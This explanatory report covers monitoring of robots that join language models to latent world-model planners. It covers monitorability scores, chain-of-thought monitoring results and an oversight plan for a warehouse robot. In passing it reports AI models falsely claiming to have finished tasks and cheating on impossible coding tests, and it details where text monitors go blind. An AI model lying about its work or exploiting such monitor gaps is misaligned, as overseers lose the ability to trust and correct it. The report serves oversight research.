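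*RxBrain* (2026), from Tencent's robotics laboratory and its partners, answers questions about what the cameras have already recorded and plans in both words and pictures. It writes a step, generates an image of how the scene should look afterwards, and re-encodes that image before writing the next step. A plan for the warehouse might consist of "drive to the end of the long aisle", a picture of the bay, "lower the parcel", and a picture of the parcel on the floor.

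The images in RxBrain's plans affect the later steps, unlike the decoded pictures of most latent planners. An inspector can therefore replace an image and see what changes. The version of RxBrain extended to control a robot adds a separate action model, so an inspector would have to test whether the robot's movements follow the written and pictured plan.

A language model can also simulate futures entirely in text. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), the model writes out actions and the resulting changes in the world, and a second model scores how far the described outcome is from the goal.

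### Prototypes and products

The results above come from prototypes tested on recordings, in simulations and on research robots. Researchers tested PiJEPA on recorded drives, FOREWARN on one type of robot arm, and the world action models on benchmarks and a few physical tasks. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a September 2026 survey by Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, says that researchers usually develop perception, action and world models separately, and that the resulting systems struggle in unstructured environments.

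It is unclear whether any commercial robot, vehicle or assistant already runs one of these designs. Companies have worked on several of them, including Tencent on RxBrain and the robot maker Astribot on PLaW-VLA. The code for PiJEPA, RxBrain and Lee's system is public, so other companies could use these designs without publishing anything.

A description such as "a language model with a world model" could fit any of the five designs in the table at the start of this section, so an inspector has to ask the supplier of each product for a diagram. It needs to show what each component receives, which component chooses the action, and whether the system compares several futures or predicts only one.

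## Monitoring a system that plans partly in text and partly in latent states

A robot that joins a language model to a latent planner produces two records of each decision, one in words and one in vectors. The words are much easier to check. A separate program, the *monitor*, can read every instruction, description and answer as it appears and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. But a monitor that reads only text can't catch a problem that never appears in the text.

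### What the text leaves out

How much a text-only monitor misses depends on the design:

| Design | Choice among rollouts | Discarded alternatives | Side effects the instruction doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction starts the search | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Instruction scores the futures | Missing, apart from the goal | Missing | Missing |
| Language model ranks described futures | Readable | Readable for plans on the short list | Readable if a description mentions them |
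| World action model | No such choice takes place | None exist | Missing |
| Question-answering world model | Partly readable from the answers | Readable if the log keeps the answers for every route | Readable if somebody asks |

The only text in PiJEPA is a single instruction, which doesn't describe the 128 candidate routes its planner compares. FOREWARN puts much more into text, since a language model chooses from six plans described in words, but those six come from 100 proposals that are not themselves described.

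A monitor needs to know the alternative plans to tell a necessary risk from an avoidable one. Suppose the log contains the sentence "the robot drives down the short aisle, passing a worker". This may have been the best plan available if a forklift was blocking the long aisle, but it was reckless if the long aisle was empty, and the sentence would be the same in either case.

A plan's text description can omit side effects even without any attempt to hide them. Suppose a robot is told to "take this parcel to bay 4", but the bay is full, and in the selected rollout the robot leaves the parcel beside the bay, in front of a fire exit. The description might be "the robot delivers the parcel to bay 4", which matches the instruction. The latent states may contain the parcel's position, but the monitor doesn't receive them.

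### What language adds

An instruction to keep away from people states a condition, so engineers can train a probe for that condition and use it to check every rollout. This is harder when the goal is a photograph, because a photograph doesn't show which of its details matter.

Inspectors can also question a language model afterwards. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes asking models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their original reasoning was still in context. Monitors did better when given the new reasoning, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Giving them only the new answers helped less. These results are preliminary. If a robot's language model picked a plan from six sentences, its answers can't cover what those sentences left out unless engineers also give it the saved rollouts.

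Descriptions are useful because engineers can check whether they are true, which they can't do with a latent distance of 1.44. For example, they can check "The robot passes at least a metre from the worker" by examining the rollout and then having the robot drive the route with a dummy in the worker's place.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. The full paper on OpenAI's evaluations, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores this by multiplying two rates:

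score = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases correctly passed)

The result is called g-mean². A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that never raises an alarm scores 0, however rare the danger is.

To calculate the score, researchers need to know the truth about each case. In *intervention evaluations*, Guan and colleagues change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In *process evaluations*, the monitor has to find one of the few known solutions to a mathematics or physics problem in the model's reasoning. *Outcome-property evaluations* use behaviour that researchers can label from the result. For example, if a program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

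Interventions suit a robot well because engineers can change an instruction and rerun the decision. Suppose that marking parcels "urgent" raises the share of trips through the short aisle from 25% to 85%. Some of those trips would have gone that way without the label, and nobody can tell which. But if the label never discourages the robot from taking the short aisle, it must account for at least (85 − 25) / 85 = 71% of them. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of these trips to the label gets the maximum sensitivity score of 1, while one that attributes only 40% gets 0.40 / 0.706 = 0.57. This standard is lenient because the label's true share can be higher than the minimum. In Guan and colleagues' example, which has the same percentages, it was 94%.

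An inspector should check which score a developer reports. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) defines its monitorability score as this sensitivity alone, so a monitor that always named the label as the cause would get a perfect score, however many false alarms it raised.

### What OpenAI found

The evaluations OpenAI published in December 2025 cover 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Monitors with access to everything generally did best.

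Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and that monitorability was generally quite low when monitors had only actions or short chains of thought. This suggests that hybrids may be hard to monitor, because their text may consist of only one instruction or half a dozen sentences. With language models, developers can sometimes make monitoring easier by running a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can nearly match a larger model's abilities, but it needs more computation.

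Monitoring also worked less well when misconduct required little thought. In one set of tasks where the tools had failed, some models falsely claimed to have finished, with no sign of the lie in their reasoning. Driving too close to a person doesn't require elaborate reasoning either, so monitoring the text may miss it too.

Guan and colleagues also rewarded a model for making its reasoning uninformative. Its chains of thought became much shorter and eventually contained filler words such as "Weasel", and the evaluations detected the change. When they penalized only three topics, monitorability dropped in just one of the 13 evaluations, so a narrower set of tests could have missed the problem. Ordinary training looked less worrying, since two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs did not reduce monitorability much overall. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports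 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### When the reasoning itself is latent

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, directly compared written and latent reasoning in four versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. One wrote out its reasoning and one answered immediately. The other two, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT, reasoned in a small number of vectors, as Coconut does.

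The models answered school mathematics problems and common-sense questions, sometimes with a hint such as a user's opinion about the answer. The monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. The hint was always correct, so the model might have given the same answer without it, and checking whether the answer matched the hint wasn't enough. Some models made little use of hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them to rely on hints and saved versions that relied on them to different degrees.

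The table gives the monitors' scores on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each pair, the first score is for the kind of data used in training and the second is for a new dataset. (The first scores are calculated from the second and the changes that Ferreira and colleagues report.)

| Model's reasoning | What the monitor reads | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
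| Written | Internal numbers at the answer | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
| Latent (CODI) | Words recovered from the vectors | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Internal numbers at the answer | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Internal numbers at the answer | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

In mathematics, a monitor that could read only the visible text did clearly better when the model wrote out its reasoning. On familiar data, decoding the model's latent vectors into words closed most of the gap. On the common-sense questions, written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage.

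The structure of the task seems to explain this. In mathematics, 79% of answers changed by a hint contradicted the last step of the written calculation, compared with 4% of other answers. In common-sense questions, a model can find plausible reasons for almost any answer. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning for only 26% of answers changed by a hint, compared with 7% of the others. Swapping in reasoning from another question to force a mismatch raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

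Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their results support this for one small model and one kind of influence, which they trained the model to show. The probe needed labelled examples, and with SIM-CoT it did little better than guessing on new common-sense questions. They didn't test whether further training could teach a model to evade the probe.

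### How far this carries over to world models

Neither study tested a planner with a world model, but the finding about mismatches seems the most likely to carry over to one. A planner's numerical scores are like the mathematics problems in that contradictions are obvious, for example if the log shows 6.0 for the short aisle and 7.5 for the long one, but the robot takes the short one. A language model choosing between described routes is more like the common-sense case, since it could justify the short aisle as faster or the long one as safer.

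The success at recovering words from CODI's latent states is less likely to carry over to world models. CODI learned its latent reasoning from written calculations, so it's not surprising that its vectors often contain numbers from those calculations. A world model learns from images and actions, so its states may contain no words to recover.

Some direct evidence comes from trials in which Wu and colleagues used FOREWARN and three other monitors to judge single plans in advance. Multiplying the monitors' average rates gives the kind of score OpenAI uses. In each pair below, the first figure is for the original task descriptions and the second is for new ones.

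| Monitor | Failing plans caught | Good plans accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 89% / 78% | 76% / 73% | 0.68 / 0.57 |
| Language model without a world model | 75% / 95% | 38% / 12% | 0.29 / 0.11 |
| Language model judging latent states without describing them | 80% / 35% | 82% / 25% | 0.66 / 0.09 |
| Classifier on latent states | 93% / 30% | 76% / 12% | 0.71 / 0.04 |

Without a world model, the language model caught 95% of failures under the new descriptions, but only because it rejected nearly everything. The two monitors that used latent states without words did well until the task description changed. FOREWARN, which used both rollouts and words, was the only monitor that stayed well above 0.25, the score expected from coin flipping. The trials were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

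### Descriptions that are fluent and wrong

A language model can write a fluent description of a rollout while barely using its latent states. If 97 of every 100 recorded drives down the short aisle end without contact, the sentence "the robot drives to the bay and delivers the parcel" will usually be right even if the model ignores the latent states. Ferreira and colleagues found an extreme case in SIM-CoT's decoder, which turns latent reasoning into text. On common-sense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative pattern about "People" for every vector.

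A correct final verdict doesn't show that the prediction behind it was right. On FOREWARN's cup task, the world model was accurate in 80% of cases, but the whole system judged 90% of plans correctly. If both figures cover the same plans, the system reached the right verdict from a wrong prediction for at least 10% of them.

The most direct test is to change the rollout and see whether the description changes too. Engineers can photograph the short aisle with and without a dummy, encode both images, and run the same actions from each. Suppose that in 50 such pairs, the description mentions a person in 40 of the rollouts with the dummy and 2 of those without. The score is then 0.80 × 0.96 = 0.77. The engineers should also use a probe to check that the dummy is still present in the predicted states. If it isn't, the error is in the world model, not the language model. Finally, they should change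 something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and check that this doesn't affect whether the description mentions a person.

Engineers can also test whether the descriptions account for the robot's choices. They give a person or a second language model the task and the descriptions, and ask which plan the robot picked. The test should include equal numbers of both choices, so that always guessing "turn" is right only half the time. In FOREWARN, the predictions should be nearly perfect because its language model chooses a plan from the descriptions. In a system that chooses by scoring latent states, poor predictions suggest that the descriptions leave out something the planner used.

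Good predictions are harder to interpret because, if the language model has access to the choice, it can make the chosen plan sound best, much as the models in Ferreira and colleagues' study generated justifications for answers that came from a hint. Engineers should therefore have it write the descriptions before the system chooses a plan.

Comparing descriptions with probes takes so little computation that the robot can do it at every decision. If the description is "the robot passes well clear of the worker" and the probe gives a minimum distance of 0.4 m, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because both depend on the same latent states. If the encoder leaves the worker out, she will be missing from both. And if both were trained on people's labels of the same videos, they may include only what a person would notice, which is the problem of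 eliciting latent knowledge.

### Lost safeguards and new points of inspection

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems, all else being equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The recommendation follows Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning in today's language models has to pass through text. If an assistant that used to write out its plans starts searching in latent space instead, overseers lose that text, and OpenAI's results suggest that monitoring the assistant's actions would be a poor substitute.

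Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. They worried more about the precedent than about any one system, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

The case for explicit planners depends on what a robot would use instead. Many robots run a policy that turns images directly into motor commands and produces no text. Adding a world model and a search to such a robot removes no text, and it gives an inspector rollouts to record, test and edit. Ferreira and colleagues' results also give some evidence that access to internals can compensate for missing text.

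These positions are compatible because they concern hybrids that replace different kinds of system. Oversight gets harder when a hybrid replaces a language model that planned in writing, unless engineers have shown that the hybrid's readouts are as informative as the text was. If the hybrid instead replaces a policy with no readable plan, oversight gets easier, provided that the operator logs the rollouts and lets inspectors change them. World action models such as PLaW-VLA, which compare no alternatives, offer the least help with oversight.

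### An oversight plan for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot now takes spoken instructions. A language model turns each instruction into a goal and a list of conditions. A policy proposes 100 routes, a world model predicts where they lead, and a program picks six that differ clearly. The language model then describes the six outcomes and chooses one.

For each decision, the operator should log:

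- the instruction, and the goal and conditions that the language model derived from it
- the camera images, the software versions and the random seeds
- all 100 routes with their predicted states
- the six descriptions, and the probability the language model gave to each option
- the result of every check, and the commands that the robot carried out

Running the world model on all 100 routes takes more computation than running it on six, but it lets an inspector look for safer routes that never reached the short list. FOREWARN's latent states have 544 numbers each. At that size, with 64 steps per route and two bytes per number, the predicted states for all 100 routes take up about 7 megabytes per decision, or 70 gigabytes for 10,000 decisions.

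The robot runs these checks before it moves:

1. A second language model checks that the goal and conditions match the instruction.
2. A probe estimates how close each of the six routes comes to a person, and the robot drops any route that comes within a metre.
3. A program compares the remaining descriptions with the probe's estimates.
4. The language model gives a probability to each remaining route, and a calibrated threshold determines whether the robot acts or asks.
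5. A safety filter and a laser scanner check the next movement against fresh readings. They repeat this at every step, because the language model's choice may already be several seconds old.

#### When the robot asks a person

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) offers a method for the fourth check that builds on FOREWARN. It adds the option "none of the above", and the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one route is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to correct its movements.

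*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using cases where people have marked the right options. For each case, it takes the lowest probability that the language model gave to any right option. With 80 cases and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 12th lowest of these numbers, so 69 of the 80 cases keep all their right options. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the warehouse robot's language model gives 0.55 to the short aisle, 0.35 to the long one and 0.10 to "none of the above". Both aisles are above the threshold, so the robot asks whether saving time matters more than keeping away from the worker.

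Language models tend to be overconfident when they rate the options directly. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a user tells the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all the proposed plans use the right-hand hole. The model strongly favours that hole, even though the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, rate the options under each meaning, and combine the results.

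Suppose all the warehouse robot's routes pass close to people, and the model assigns a 30% probability to the user accepting this. If "none of the above" gets 5% in the case where the user would accept it and 90% in the case where they wouldn't, its total probability is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.90 ≈ 65%.

On two tasks with a real robot arm, this method needed human help at a rate of 0.05 to 0.06 per step. The rate was 0.06 to 0.10 when a person watched and intervened at will, and 0.16 to 0.26 when the robot asked for help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed. These figures count a spoken question as a single step, because answering one is much easier than steering the arm.

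Yuan and colleagues prove that the kept options include every correct one at least as often as the target requires. The proof assumes that new situations resemble the calibration cases and that the descriptions are faithful. If all the descriptions leave out a worker, the robot may drive towards her with high confidence. A target of 85% is also far too low to keep people safe. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases, and a 99.9% target at least 999. With fewer, the method keeps every option and the robot always asks.

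The warehouse robot should therefore also ask a person whenever a description contradicts the probe or the second check removes all the routes. It should stand still while it waits for an answer. The person needs to see the descriptions, decoded pictures and probe estimates for both the preferred route and the best alternative.

#### Detection with and without the latent states

Suppose the language model's preferred route would bring the robot dangerously close to a person in 200 of 10,000 decisions. The encoder represents the person in 180 of these cases, and the descriptions mention the person in 120 of those 180.

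A text monitor flags 95% of the dangers mentioned in the descriptions and falsely flags 1% of the 9,800 safe decisions. A probe flags 90% of the dangers that the encoder represents and falsely flags 2% of the safe decisions. The monitor's and the probe's errors are independent wherever both have the necessary information.

| What engineers monitor | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Score |
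|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 114 | 86 | 98 | 0.56 |
| Latent states only | 162 | 38 | 196 | 0.79 |
| Both | 173 | 27 | 292 | 0.84 |

Access to the latent states reduces the number of missed dangers from 86 to 27. Even a perfect text monitor couldn't achieve this, because it would catch only the 120 dangers that the descriptions mention. If a person needs 20 seconds to deal with each false alarm, the 292 over the 10,000 decisions take about an hour and 40 minutes.

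Both monitors miss the 20 people whom the encoder left out, so multiplying their miss rates of 43% and 19% gives too low an estimate of the dangers that both miss, only 16 of the 200. The laser scanner doesn't use the encoder, so it can still detect those people. If it catches 90% of the dangers that the other two miss, about 3 of the 200 remain undetected. But a shelf that hides a worker from the camera may also hide her from the scanner, so engineers should put dummies behind such shelves and measure how many the robot misses.
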